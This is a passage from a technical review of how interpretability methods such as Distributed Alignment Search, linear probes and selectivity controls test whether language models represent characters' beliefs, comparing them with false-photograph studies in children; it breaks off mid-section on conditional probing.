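Models without instruction tuning first received a few worked examples, which used different verbs and sentence patterns from the test. The models then completed the belief ending correctly 82% to 100% of the time and gave the real colour in at most 3% of cases, so they showed almost no reality bias in their answers on this task.

The researchers then looked for the activations responsible, using Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), a method from *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023). DAS is a form of interchange intervention for information that is spread over many activations. In one of the paper's examples, a tiny network computes whether two inputs are both true, but each of its two neurons contains a mixture of both inputs. Copying one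 neuron's value from a run with two true inputs into a run with "false, true" should change the answer to "true", but it doesn't. If the researcher first rotates the coordinates by 20 degrees, each new coordinate contains just one input, and copying the coordinate for the first input changes the answer to "true".

In a language model, the right coordinates are unknown, so DAS learns them. Let h₁ be the activations in the run to be changed and h₂ those in the run that supplies the new information. The intervention replaces h₁ with

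h₁ + RRᵀ(h₂ − h₁)

The columns of R are perpendicular unit vectors that span a small subspace of the activation space. The formula replaces the part of h₁ in this subspace with the corresponding part of h₂ and leaves the rest of h₁ unchanged. Training adjusts R, but not the model, so that this replacement changes the answer as intended. If h₁ comes from a text in which Anna believes the cup is blue and h₂ from one in which she believes it is red, the answer should change from "blue" to "red".

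The researcher usually chooses the number of directions in advance, although *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version of DAS that learns the number too. Steele and colleagues used eight-dimensional subspaces to compare different kinds of belief.

### One slot for believed and actual colours

Steele and colleagues trained a subspace at the token that carries the colour, so that copying it would change the model's answer about Anna's belief. They then tested whether copying the same subspace would also change the answer about the real cup. A transfer of 1 would mean that copying it affected both answers equally.

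| Model | Transfer between belief and reality |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.95 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.89 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.87 |
| Random subspace | 0.03 |

The subspace seems to hold a colour without marking whether it is the believed or the real one, so Steele and colleagues call it a value slot. The result also held at five depths in Qwen2.5-7B, and the transfer was 0.94 in Qwen2.5-14B with materials instead of colours.

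A probe at this position could therefore decode "blue" perfectly without detecting that blue is what Anna believes. Training it only on sentences about beliefs would not reveal the problem, because every colour they mention is part of a belief. A researcher should also test it on sentences about reality. If it decodes "red" from "In reality the cup is red" just as well, it is detecting colour rather than belief.

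The colour word's position still contains information about whose colour it is, since a linear probe there could distinguish believed from real colours perfectly. But the value slot worked almost equally well for both, so the model's choice between them must depend on something else. A probe at the colour word can therefore fail by reading a value without its owner, or by reading the owner from information that doesn't determine the model's answer.

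### A router at the end of the question

Steele and colleagues found the choice between belief and reality at the last token of the question. They took activations from a separate text about a belief, with a different object and colour, such as "Ben believes the bowl is green". They copied a learned subspace of these activations into the last token of "The cup is", which the model would normally complete with "red".

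The answer became "blue", Anna's belief about the cup, every time. This would be expected if the subspace carried an instruction to answer from the character's perspective. If it carried a colour, the answer would have become "green". A second subspace, trained on texts about reality, always changed answers about Anna's belief to the real colour. Steele and colleagues call these subspaces routers because they select which stored value the model gives.

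The belief router and the reality router are largely separate. When the researchers substituted either one for the other, it produced at most 0.16 of the intended effect in the three main models. In further runs with Qwen models, the leakage reached 0.28, just under the limit of 0.30 that the team had set before testing Mistral and OLMo. The two subspaces are also nearly perpendicular.

This matters for the standard probing data, where the text ends with a plain statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk". The statement isn't attributed to anyone, so it resembles "The cup is", which the models completed with the real colour 75% to 100% of the time. The activations at the last token may therefore reflect the real state more than Noor's belief because the text gives no cue to take her perspective. That could contribute to the lower accuracy of protagonist probes. A researcher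 could test this by adding "Noor thinks that" before the statement, but the addition would have to appear in both true-belief and false-belief items because it would bring back the effects of "thinks" discussed above.

Layer depth may matter as well as token position. Bortoletto and colleagues could decode the oracle label in the earliest layers but the protagonist label only at intermediate depth. Steele and colleagues see this as consistent with storing values first and choosing between them later. But the oracle label is also the simpler of the two in those data, so it would probably be decodable earlier even in a model without a router.

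### Beliefs the text states and beliefs the reader infers

The text states Anna's belief, but the reader must derive Noor's from what Noor saw. To compare stated and derived beliefs, Steele and colleagues used their stories about Carol and the two painters for the derived ones.

They trained one subspace on asserted beliefs and another on derived beliefs, then used each to change the other kind of answer. In models without instruction tuning, the transfer was between 0.74 and 0.97. The two subspaces share about three of their eight dimensions, which suggests that both kinds of belief use much of the same value slot. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the transfer was 0.89 from derived to asserted beliefs but only 0.47 in the other direction.

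The next experiment changed the text instead of the activations. Swapping which painter Carol could see changed the answer in 99% of cases for Qwen2.5-7B, 98.5% for Qwen2.5-14B and 99.5% for Mistral-7B. When the text stated the belief outright, adding a sentence about what the character could see left the answer unchanged in 100% of cases for both Qwen models and 95% for Mistral.

This comes close to the test proposed earlier, where Noor learns about the swap from her coworker, so changing what she saw should make no difference. If the model always applied the access rule, the added sentence would have affected asserted beliefs too. An asserted belief can still change when the character sees something new. As described earlier, GPT-4o-mini usually switched to the new colour when the character saw the object repainted. When the text restated the original belief after the repainting, the model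 returned to the stated colour every time.

The visibility swap is weaker evidence about how the model derives a belief. The swap reverses the correct answer, so any model that solves the task will change its answer. A model could do this by finding the painter named after "sees" and giving that painter's colour, without reasoning further about Carol. Steele and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment shows a dependence on visibility but does not locate the computation inside the model.

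### Could the subspaces be a product of the search?

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, raise a general objection to methods like DAS. They prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, a researcher who can apply any reversible transformation to the activations can match any neural network to any algorithm. In one experiment, their non-linear transformations achieved perfect results on language models with random weights. These models couldn't do the task at all, so the algorithm came from the search for a transformation, not from the models.

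The theorem doesn't cover linear methods such as the one Steele and colleagues used. But Sutter and colleagues found that linear transformations sometimes performed better under intervention than the network did on the task, so the transformations may also learn part of the task. An eight-dimensional subspace in a model of this size has tens of thousands of adjustable parameters, so it could overfit.

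Geiger and colleagues found that a perfect result can mislead in another way. A subspace in one of their models appeared to encode whether one word implied another, as "dog" implies "mammal". Further analysis showed that it encoded the identities of the two words, not the relation between them. Similarly, a subspace that seems to encode belief could instead encode perceptual access and the two possible world states.

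Steele and colleagues reply that they compared every effect with random subspaces, and that their results have a structure that overfitting alone would not produce. For example, a subspace they trained only on beliefs also controlled answers about reality. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), they add that subspaces trained on one kind of context transfer to others, such as fiction.

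Their best reply is an experiment without copying. They removed the router's directions from the model's activations during an ordinary run and measured how often it still answered correctly:

| Model | Belief questions | Reality questions |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 96% → 0% | 100% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% → 0% | 77% → 2% |

The answers shifted towards the other perspective, but removing a random subspace or the wrong router had little effect. This is good evidence that the models use these directions in normal operation, although Qwen's accuracy was modest to begin with.

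Generalisation is less certain. A transformation that Sutter and colleagues trained on some names failed on others. Steele and colleagues tested new items, but drew them from the same few templates and small set of colours and names. Training a subspace on some colours and testing it on others would be a stricter test. One of Steele and colleagues' controls also failed on the Qwen models. Copying a belief router into a question that already asked about a belief should have changed nothing, but it disrupted some answers.

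The interventions cover models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, and the 7B Qwen models passed the accuracy requirements on only one of five samples of items. The router experiments also use only asserted beliefs. In Noor's story, the model has to infer her belief before it can select it, and nobody has yet tested whether the same routers control that answer.

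## Beliefs compared with pictures, fiction and the past

A probe could track the content of Noor's belief perfectly without detecting anything specific to minds. Suppose a camera films the coffee shop counter as Noor pours oat milk into the pitcher. If the camera is off when the oat milk is swapped for almond milk, the recording still shows oat milk. If it is on, the recording ends with almond milk. The recording therefore matches Noor's belief in all four rows of the standard table, and a model could treat Noor as a camera that is sometimes off. In simpler texts, where the belief always differs from reality, a probe only has to find the value that doesn't match reality.

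### The false-photograph task

Developmental psychologists faced the same ambiguity. Three-year-olds might fail false-belief tasks because they misunderstand minds, or because they have trouble with any representation that conflicts with reality. *On the Preschooler's Problem with the False Belief Task* (Zaitchik-Samet, 1989) separated these explanations by replacing the belief with a photograph, a method that became known as the false-photograph task.

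In one of her puppet shows, Bert puts Rubber Duckie on a bed and takes a Polaroid picture. Ernie then moves Rubber Duckie to the bathtub. The experimenter holds up the photograph with its back to the child and asks where Rubber Duckie is in the picture. If the children's difficulty were specific to understanding minds, this question should have been easy, because a photograph is a visible object and they had just practised taking one.

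The photograph questions were no easier than the belief questions. In one experiment, four-year-olds answered 94% of the belief questions correctly but only 72% of the photograph questions, although they remembered where the object had been when Bert took the picture. Zaitchik-Samet also tested whether children simply lost track of the events, using a tube with a removable rod. The child pulled out the rod to drop one toy to the bottom, then put in a second toy with the rod back in place. Like the camera, the tube acted on only one of the objects, but it produced no representation. The older children always knew where both toys were, yet they correctly answered only 63% of the photograph questions in that experiment. She concluded that young children's difficulty extends to representations in general.

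Equal difficulty doesn't establish that children use the same ability for the false-belief and photograph tasks. Perner, Leekam and colleagues (1998), in *Misrepresentation and Referential Confusion*, matched the two tasks more closely and again found similar average scores, but a child's score on one poorly predicted the same child's score on the other. Drawing attention to the back of the photograph helped with the photograph task, while drawing attention to the person with the false belief did not help with the belief task. Similarly, a probe for beliefs and a probe for photographs may be equally accurate but use different information, so a researcher has to test whether one probe works on both.

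### Outdated photographs and false signs

Children with autism often fail false-belief tasks but pass the photograph version. Saxe (2006), in *The neuroscience of theory of mind*, called this the clearest evidence at the time for an ability specific to beliefs. *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* describes the same pattern in deaf children whose hearing parents do not sign.

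The objection is that the photograph in this task isn't false, because it correctly shows where Rubber Duckie was when Bert took it, whereas a false belief is wrong about the present. *Social cognitive impairment and autism* (Leekam, 2016) reviews a control that is closer to false belief, the false-sign task. An arrow indicates that an ice cream van is at the playground, the van moves to the church, and the child must say where the sign shows the van to be.

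This control seems to weaken the case for a belief-specific ability. Performance on false signs correlated strongly with performance on false beliefs, even after researchers controlled for age and scores on the photograph task. Training on one could improve the other, whereas training did not transfer between photographs and beliefs. Children with autism did as badly on a similar task with a false signal as on false beliefs. They also failed a version that required almost no language, so the wording is less likely to have been the problem.

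Brain imaging results are more mixed. Rebecca Saxe and Nancy Kanwisher reported in 2003 that part of the right temporo-parietal junction, a region above and behind the ear, responded to stories about people's beliefs but not to non-social stories about false representations. In *Activity in Right Temporo-Parietal Junction is Not Selective for Theory-of-Mind*, Mitchell disputed that this region is specific to beliefs. In later scans, the peak responses to belief stories and to shifts of attention were 6 to 10 millimetres apart, which suggests that they come from neighbouring regions.

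According to *Left inferior-parietal lobe activity in perspective tasks* (Arora, Weiss and colleagues, 2015), two studies found that false signs produced about the same response as photographs in the right parietal region, and a weaker response than beliefs. On the left, false signs produced about the same response as beliefs and a stronger one than photographs. People may therefore use some mental processes for anything that misrepresents the present, and others mainly for beliefs.

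### Nine kinds of alternative world in language models

In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, the broadest comparison in language models, Steele and colleagues compared beliefs with eight other contexts: paintings, films, dreams, reported speech, the past, yesterday, hypotheticals and possibilities. A typical text reads "In reality, the cup is blue. In the painting, the cup is green", with the two sentences in random order. The text ends by mentioning the cup again without giving its colour.

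At that final mention, linear probes on Qwen2.5-3B decoded the real colour with 96% accuracy and the painting's colour with 94%, where chance is 25%. Accuracy for the alternative colour was between 89% and 95% across all nine contexts, but fell to between 69% and 84% when the researchers varied the phrasing. Probes with randomly shuffled labels stayed at 25% to 27%, so the original probes were not just fitting arbitrary labels.

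The shuffled labels don't test whether the model connects green with the painting, or even with the cup. When the text also described another object, with its own real and painted colours, the probe could decode that object's colours almost as well from the same position. It was only 7 points more accurate for the right object in Qwen and 9 in Pythia, and this advantage disappeared after about 16 sentences of colour-free padding. Much of the probes' accuracy therefore seems to reflect which colours the text mentioned. Steele and colleagues suggest that the model rereads the colour from the earlier text when it needs it.

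Their interventions provide better evidence of a shared mechanism. They used Distributed Alignment Search, described above, to find a subspace that switched the model's answer from the real colour to the alternative one in a single context, such as hypotheticals. They then used the same subspace on other contexts, including beliefs, and calculated a transfer index:

transfer index = (success on other contexts − success of a random subspace) / (success on the original context − success of a random subspace)

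An index of 0 means the subspace did no better than a random one, and 1 means it worked as well on the other contexts as on its own. The random baseline matters because random subspaces of the same size switched the answer 28% to 38% of the time.

| Model | Success on original context | Success on other contexts | Transfer index | Range over three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 100% | 81–85% | 0.73 | 0.67–0.78 |
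| Pythia-2.8B | 100% | 92% | 0.89 | 0.88–0.89 |
| Falcon3-3B | 100% | 79–84% | 0.71 | 0.66–0.74 |

Steele and colleagues decided in advance to treat 0.7 or more as evidence of a single mechanism. All three averages reached that level, though Qwen and Falcon3 each had a run below it. A subspace trained on the past also worked on sentences about the future, which were not in the original set.

Belief did not stand out from the other contexts. Probes that identified the type of context transferred best within four groups: beliefs and reported speech, hypotheticals and possibilities, the two past contexts, and paintings, films and dreams. But belief was no further from hypotheticals than groups usually were from one another. In the interventions, only painting partly stood out, because its subspace transferred less well to the other contexts.

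Much of this transfer has a simpler possible explanation. Each text contains only the real colour and one alternative, so the subspace may carry a signal that means "give the colour that isn't real". That signal would work equally well for Anna's belief and for a painting, even though it doesn't indicate which one the question is about. Steele and colleagues leave open whether two such contexts have separate routers. They found separate routers for what someone used to believe and what the same person believes now, but this is unsurprising because the training required each subspace to distinguish those two.

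### Must a belief representation be specific to minds?

On one interpretation, these results undermine the claim that belief probes detect beliefs. If the same subspace represents Anna's belief, what a painting shows and how things were yesterday, then the probe has found alternative content, and it is called a belief probe only because its training sentences were about beliefs. Pythia-2.8B had the highest transfer index but did badly on the stories about Carol and the two painters, so a model can evidently have the shared subspace without being very good at inferring beliefs.

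The other interpretation is that a model may properly use general machinery to track beliefs. The evidence on false signs suggests that people do too, and nobody concludes from it that adults have no concept of belief. On this view, a belief is distinguished by how it gets its content. Noor's belief depends on what she saw or heard, while the content of a photograph depends on where the camera was pointing and when someone pressed the button. A model that applied the right rule to each could store both contents in the same format.

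This seems the better standard, because requiring a separate format would exclude an efficient system that answered every question about beliefs correctly for the right reasons. But it makes probe accuracy less informative, because the probe may find only the shared format. Evidence for belief therefore has to come from the step that derives the content. In the visibility experiments described above, Steele and colleagues showed that derived beliefs depend on what the character saw, but a camera's recording depends in much the same way on what was in front of the lens.

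One result suggests that even the process of inferring a value is partly shared between beliefs and pictures. Steele and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-14B on beliefs and paintings whose colours the text either stated or left the model to infer. A subspace trained on inferred beliefs had 0.996 of its full effect on answers about inferred paintings. Subspaces trained on stated colours worked about equally well on stated and inferred ones (0.77 and 0.75). The model therefore seems to mark a value as inferred in a similar way in both contexts. However, the intervention acts where the model has already stored the colour, so the earlier steps could still differ. The result also comes from a single model.

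### Photograph controls in language models

No probing study appears to have trained a probe on beliefs and tested it on matched photograph stories. *Boosting Theory-of-Mind Performance in Large Language Models via Prompting* (2023) used such stories, but as a control for models' answers, after finding that people did about equally well on photograph scenarios (86%) and mental-state scenarios (87%).

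Two later studies used belief and photograph stories to look inside models, with a method borrowed from brain imaging. The researcher finds the units (individual activations) that respond most differently to the two kinds of story, sets them to zero and measures how much performance drops. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to 11 language models, using ten stories of each kind. Removing the selected units did not lower theory-of-mind scores significantly more than removing random ones. Removing units selected for hard arithmetic lowered those scores more.

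*On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) used 100 new stories per condition and 20 models, and included several other contrasts. Averaged over all of them, removing the selected units did lower theory-of-mind scores more than removing the least responsive units, but the extra drop was small, about a quarter of the total effect in the paper's statistical model. Removing units selected with the belief stories also impaired entity tracking, the ability to keep track of objects and their states, about as much as it impaired theory of mind.

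Neither study closely matches its belief and photograph stories. In one of Tsvilodub and colleagues' examples, the belief story is about Tom and his keys, while the photograph story has no named characters and its "photograph" is an old bus timetable. A unit that responds to people would distinguish the two stories, and so would a probe.

### A matched experiment for probes

A better comparison would keep Noor and her coworker in every story. Suppose Noor puts the pitcher in the fridge and the coworker moves it to the counter. The shop also has a photograph of the pitcher and a note that gives its location.

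| Source of the content | Version that gives "counter" | Version that gives "fridge" |
|---|---|---|
| Noor | she sees the move | she misses the move |
| Photograph | the coworker takes it after the move | the coworker takes it before the move |
| Note | the coworker updates it | the coworker leaves it unchanged |

The versions that give "counter" are necessary because without them the probe could just reject the real location. *Why Do Children Who Solve False Belief Tasks* describes a similar "true photo" condition for children, in which the camera takes the picture after the object has moved. Every test statement could begin "According to Noor", "According to the photo" or "According to the note", which would avoid the effect of the word "thinks".

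The researcher would train a probe on Noor's versions and test it on the photographs and notes. Some stories should also include sources that disagree. For example, Noor could watch the move after the coworker has taken the photograph, so that the correct answer is "counter" for Noor and "fridge" for the photograph.

| Result | What it would favour |
|---|---|
| The belief probe fails on photographs and notes, although probes trained on those work | a representation specific to beliefs, provided that cues such as "sees" don't explain the failure |
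| It works on notes but not photographs | a representation of claims about the present, whoever or whatever makes them |
| It works on both, but gives Noor and the photograph the same answer when they disagree | alternative content with no link to its source |
| It works on both and separates them when they disagree, and changing the activations for what Noor saw changes only her answer | shared machinery with a separate way of deriving beliefs |

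The experiment could also ask where Noor will go to get the pitcher. Her belief should determine the answer, while an old photograph should make no difference unless she looks at it. This question needs a separate test because a model may draw further conclusions without using the value it reports. Steele and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-3B a rule that assigned blue and green objects to Anna and red and brown ones to Ben. Changing the subspace for the reported colour always changed the colour the model named, but never changed who got the object.

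## Control tasks and probe selectivity

Steele and colleagues retrained some of their probes on shuffled labels, and those probes scored no better than chance. Researchers often use such comparisons to argue that a belief probe has found something real in a model's activations. The method comes from work on grammar, where it is used only to estimate how much of a probe's accuracy could come from the probe's own memorisation.

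### Random labels for words

Suppose a probe learns to tell nouns from verbs. The activations may encode the part of speech, or they may only identify the word, and the probe has memorised from its training examples that "table" is usually a noun. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control tasks to measure how much a probe can memorise.

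They assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random. Every occurrence of the word kept the same tag, whatever the context, so "table" might always count as an adverb. A probe can do well on new sentences only by recognising the word and recalling its arbitrary tag. The measure they proposed is

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The table gives their results for ELMo, a language model from 2018.

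| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes are about equally accurate on the real task, but the large MLP can memorise almost any assignment of tags to words, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first contextual layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes words easier to identify, so the probe may rely more on word identity there.

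A control task works only if each word keeps the same random tag throughout. Because "table" has the same tag in the training and test sentences, a probe that memorises can score far above chance. If every occurrence had its own random tag, nothing a probe memorised would apply to new sentences, and every probe would do no better than chance on them.

High accuracy on a control task doesn't always mean that the probe is too powerful. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a method that prompts the model to produce the labels. The method scored 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective in the comparison, although the researchers' other tests suggested the opposite. They questioned the assumption that accuracy on random tags reflects only the probe. Activations that identify a word already contain much of what a probe needs to look up the word's tag.

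### The information-theoretic objection

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that researchers shouldn't penalise powerful probes at all. They define the goal of probing as estimating the mutual information between the label T and the activations R:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty, in bits, about the label before seeing the activations, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Nobody can measure H(T | R) directly, but a probe's expected cross-entropy loss is never lower than it. Subtracting that loss from H(T) therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and the probe with the lowest loss gives the tightest bound. On this view, there is no difference between a probe that "learns the task" and activations that encode the answer.

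Instead of control tasks, Pimentel and colleagues use control functions, which discard part of the information in the activations. Their examples keep the identity of the word and discard its context. The gain is the number of bits that the full activations provide beyond the reduced version, c(R):

gain = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)) = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R)

Uncertainty about English parts of speech was initially 3.61 bits. A standard context-free word vector reduced it to 0.39 bits, and the activations of BERT, an early Transformer, reduced it to 0.23, a gain of only 0.16 bits over the word vector. In six of the eleven languages tested, the estimated gain was zero or negative, although the true gain can't be negative. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) explains that the error in this estimate is the difference between how far the word-vector probe and the BERT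 probe each fall short of an ideal probe.

Pimentel and colleagues point out that a model computes its activations from the sentence, so the activations can't contain more information about grammar than the sentence does. If different sentences always produce different activations, they can't contain less either. By this argument, a perfect probe would measure a property of the language and reveal nothing about the model. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should study how easily a probe can extract the information, but they don't offer a way to measure this.

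The problem is worse for belief because, in the standard data, whether Noor saw the swap (a) and which milk the statement names (s) together determine the protagonist label. A powerful enough probe would therefore recover the label from any activations that encode both a and s, or even from the text itself, so how easily the label can be extracted matters more here than how much information about it is present.

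### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how easily labels can be extracted from activations. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels. The measure is the number of bits she must send for Bob to know the labels too. If the activations have a simple relationship to the labels, a few examples are enough to train a good probe, and the remaining labels take very few bits to send.

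Their "online code" sends the labels in blocks and uses all the earlier blocks to train a probe for the next one:

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1)

K is the number of possible labels, and t₁ is the size of the first block, which Alice must send without a trained probe. pᵢ is the probability that a probe trained on the first i blocks assigns to the correct labels in the next block. L is small when the probe learns quickly.

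Their other method, the "variational code", adds the cost of describing the probe to the cost of sending the labels:

L = KL(β ‖ α) − E[Σ log₂ p(label | activations)]

Here α is a distribution over the probe's weights that Alice and Bob agree on in advance, and β is the distribution after training. The KL term measures how far training moved the distribution from α. This term is large when the probe needs many precise weights, as it does when memorising.

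Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a larger MLP. At ELMo's embedding layer, which doesn't use context, the probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), so its selectivity was negative. But the description length, measured with the online code, was 302 kilobits for the random tags and 173 for the real ones. Of ten probe designs tested at this layer, only two were more accurate on the real task, but all ten had a shorter description length for it.

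Description length therefore detects memorisation more reliably than accuracy does, and the researcher doesn't need to tune the probe's size. But a short code shows only that something in the activations predicts the labels.

### Belief probes in twelve language models

Bortoletto and colleagues ran the most extensive set of controls on belief probes. They tested six Llama-2 models (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, each with and without chat training) and six Pythia models (five base models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and a fine-tuned version of the 6.9-billion-parameter model). They trained probes on every layer of each model, using the setup described at the start.

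Oracle accuracy quickly approached 100% in the larger models. Protagonist accuracy peaked at intermediate layers and varied much more between models. It reached about 80% in Llama-2-13B but only about 60% in Pythia-12B, which saw far less text in training. Fine-tuning raised protagonist accuracy by up to 29 points in the 7B Llama model and 26 points in the 6.9B Pythia model, but made little difference at 70B. Bortoletto and colleagues also fitted curves of accuracy against model size. The Llama-2 curves fit very well, but each has only three points, so they add little to the finding that larger models did better.

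A linear rule on a and s is limited to 75% accuracy, as derived earlier, so it could produce Pythia-12B's 60% but not Llama-2-13B's 80% or the 7B chat model's still higher accuracy. The larger and fine-tuned Llama models therefore probably contain some feature that combines a and s. These accuracies pool the two belief conditions, so they can't be used to check whether a probe beats 50% in both, which would be a more informative test.

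The researchers then ran two controls. They randomly permuted the protagonist labels and trained new probes, which scored at chance in every model. They also used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which activations vary most, to reduce the activations to 2, 10, 100 or 1,000 dimensions before training. The probes generally kept most of their accuracy with far fewer dimensions than the model's full width.

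Bortoletto and colleagues conclude that the probes capture structured representations of belief rather than spurious correlations. The abstract of the version published in Findings of EMNLP 2025 describes the control tasks as a way to rule out confounds.

They also varied the prompt in four ways. The table shows the results for the Llama-2 models.

| Variation | Change to the text | Protagonist accuracy | Oracle accuracy |
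|---|---|---|---|
| Random | ten random tokens before the statement | generally lower | stays high |
| Misleading | an extra statement from another story | lower in every model | about 95% |
| Time specification | a note that the statement refers to the end of the story | generally lower | stays high |
| Initial belief | a sentence giving the character's first belief | higher | stays high |

Bortoletto and colleagues infer that models have robust representations of reality but brittle ones of other people's beliefs. This may be right, but some of the difference would arise with any label that depends on two variables. Suppose a distraction leaves the model with the right value of s 95% of the time and the right value of a 85% of the time, with independent errors. Oracle accuracy is then 95%. The protagonist label comes out right when both values are right or both are wrong:

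0.95 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.15 = 81.5%

The protagonist label loses far more accuracy, even though nothing specific to belief has gone wrong.

It is also odd that the initial-belief sentence improved the Llama-2 probes, since the same sentence made GPT-3.5 much worse at true-belief questions, as described earlier. The comparison is loose because the models differ, but it suggests that a sentence can help a probe without helping a model reason. The sentence may simply make the original state easier to identify.

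### What permuted labels can and cannot rule out

Permuting the labels breaks their link with Noor's belief, but also with what she saw, the word "not", the order of mention and everything else in the text. A probe that relied on any of these cues would fail on permuted labels just as a belief probe would.

The simplest case is a probe that detects only perceptual access. Suppose the task is to tell true-belief stories from false-belief stories, so that the label equals a. The probe scores 100% on the real labels and 50% on the permuted ones. Its selectivity is 50 points, the highest possible, but it has not detected a belief. The other confounds give the same result:

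| Label | What the probe detects | Real labels | Permuted labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True- or false-belief story | the word "not" | 100% | 50% | 50 |
| True- or false-belief story | whether Noor saw the swap | 100% | 50% | 50 |
| True- or false-belief story | whether Noor's belief is true | 100% | 50% | 50 |
| Oracle | which milk the story mentions last | 100% | 50% | 50 |
| Protagonist | whether the last sentence agrees with the statement | up to 100% | 50% | up to 50 |
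| Protagonist | what Noor believes | 100% | 50% | 50 |

The fourth column is constant because a permuted label has no connection with its story, so any probe will be right half the time on average on new stories. For balanced labels, selectivity is then accuracy minus 50 points, which gives no information beyond the accuracy itself.

This control differs from Hewitt and Liang's, which gave each word the same random tag every time it appeared. A probe could therefore succeed on theirs by memorising the tags, and its success was informative. Probes as large as Bortoletto and colleagues' can fit random labels in training, but they learn no pattern that carries over to the held-out pairs. This explains the chance scores, which Bortoletto and colleagues take to show that high-dimensional probes can't learn random labels.

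Description length also can't show whether a probe has decoded belief or only perceptual access. Sending the label a for 800 pairs takes 800 bits without a probe. Suppose a probe on a head that encodes access has learned the rule after 25 pairs and from then on gives the correct label a probability of 0.99. The total is then 25 + 775 × 0.0145, or about 36 bits. Permuted labels would still take at least 800 bits on average, so the code for the real labels is more than 20 times shorter, even though the probe has decoded only what Noor saw.

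Reducing the activations with PCA also limits memorisation, since a probe with ten inputs can't memorise much. But PCA ignores the labels and keeps the directions along which the activations vary most. These could easily include access, tone and negation, and two dimensions are enough to hold both a and s.

Pythia-70m, the smallest model, illustrates the problem. It has six layers and 512 numbers per token, and its oracle probe reached 95% accuracy. If permuted oracle labels gave the usual 50%, its selectivity would be 45 points, and by the same reasoning the model would have a structured representation of what is true in the story. It might, but a surface feature seems the more likely explanation, because order of mention is enough for perfect oracle accuracy and the tone of the statement would often be enough too.

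A permuted-label control is still worth running because it can expose mistakes in an experiment. It also shows how much picking the best of many probes inflates accuracy. With 160 held-out pairs, chance scores have a standard deviation of about 4 points, so the best of 36 independent chance-level probes would score about 58%. The similarity between neighbouring layers reduces this effect, but Pythia-12B's 60% still looks weak. Bortoletto and colleagues consider Pythia's accuracy too low for its probes to count as selective.

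Permuted labels could also help to explain why probes on early layers scored below chance. Ordinary overfitting should give about 50% on new stories. But a linear probe on a and s adds up separate contributions, so its scores for the four pairs from one template satisfy

score(1,1) + score(0,0) = score(1,0) + score(0,1)

where each bracket gives a and s. The protagonist label is true for the two pairs on the left and false for the two on the right. If a probe fits three of these pairs in training, it must therefore get the fourth wrong. Accuracy well below 50% is what one would expect if pairs from the same template ended up on both sides of the split. With permuted labels the fourth pair would be a coin toss, so a gap between the two scores would come from the layout of the data and have nothing to do with belief.

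The stronger reading of selectivity is still common. Barez and colleagues write that high selectivity means the representation genuinely encodes the property. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), a probe that can weigh information from many tokens scored 87.98% on DeepSeek-R1's activations, while the same probe with random labels scored 28.24%. *Reasoning Theater* used the random labels to check that the probe wasn't learning the task on its own. But a probe that worked out the answers itself would also have failed on random labels, so the check can't show whether this one did.

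### Shuffling labels within groups

A better approach is to shuffle the labels while keeping their link with one confound. *Refit the Probe* (2026) does this for position in a sequence by swapping whole series of labels between sequences, so each label stays at its original position. The control probes could still learn any pattern that depended on position alone, and their accuracy matched the level expected from position. On a bracket-matching task, the control probes reached about 24% accuracy, while the real probes reached 100%.

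*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses two controls for the position of a hidden state in a model's written reasoning. Its probes predict whether a state will recover the right answer when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control gives all states at the same position a single random label, which a probe can learn only by recovering the position. The other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the real probes scored higher than this second control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone doesn't explain their success.

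In the standard belief data, no shuffle of the protagonist labels can separate belief from the combination of a and s. Controlling for both requires shuffling labels among pairs with the same values of a and s, but those pairs all have the same label, so the shuffle changes nothing and every probe has a selectivity of zero. If the pairs are matched only on a, half the labels are true and half are false, so shuffling destroys every useful pattern, as full permutation does.

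### Conditional probing

Another option is to give the probe the confound and measure what the activations add. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, developed this method to improve on the usual comparison with a baseline B, such as the identity of the word:

usual comparison = Perf(activations) − Perf(B)

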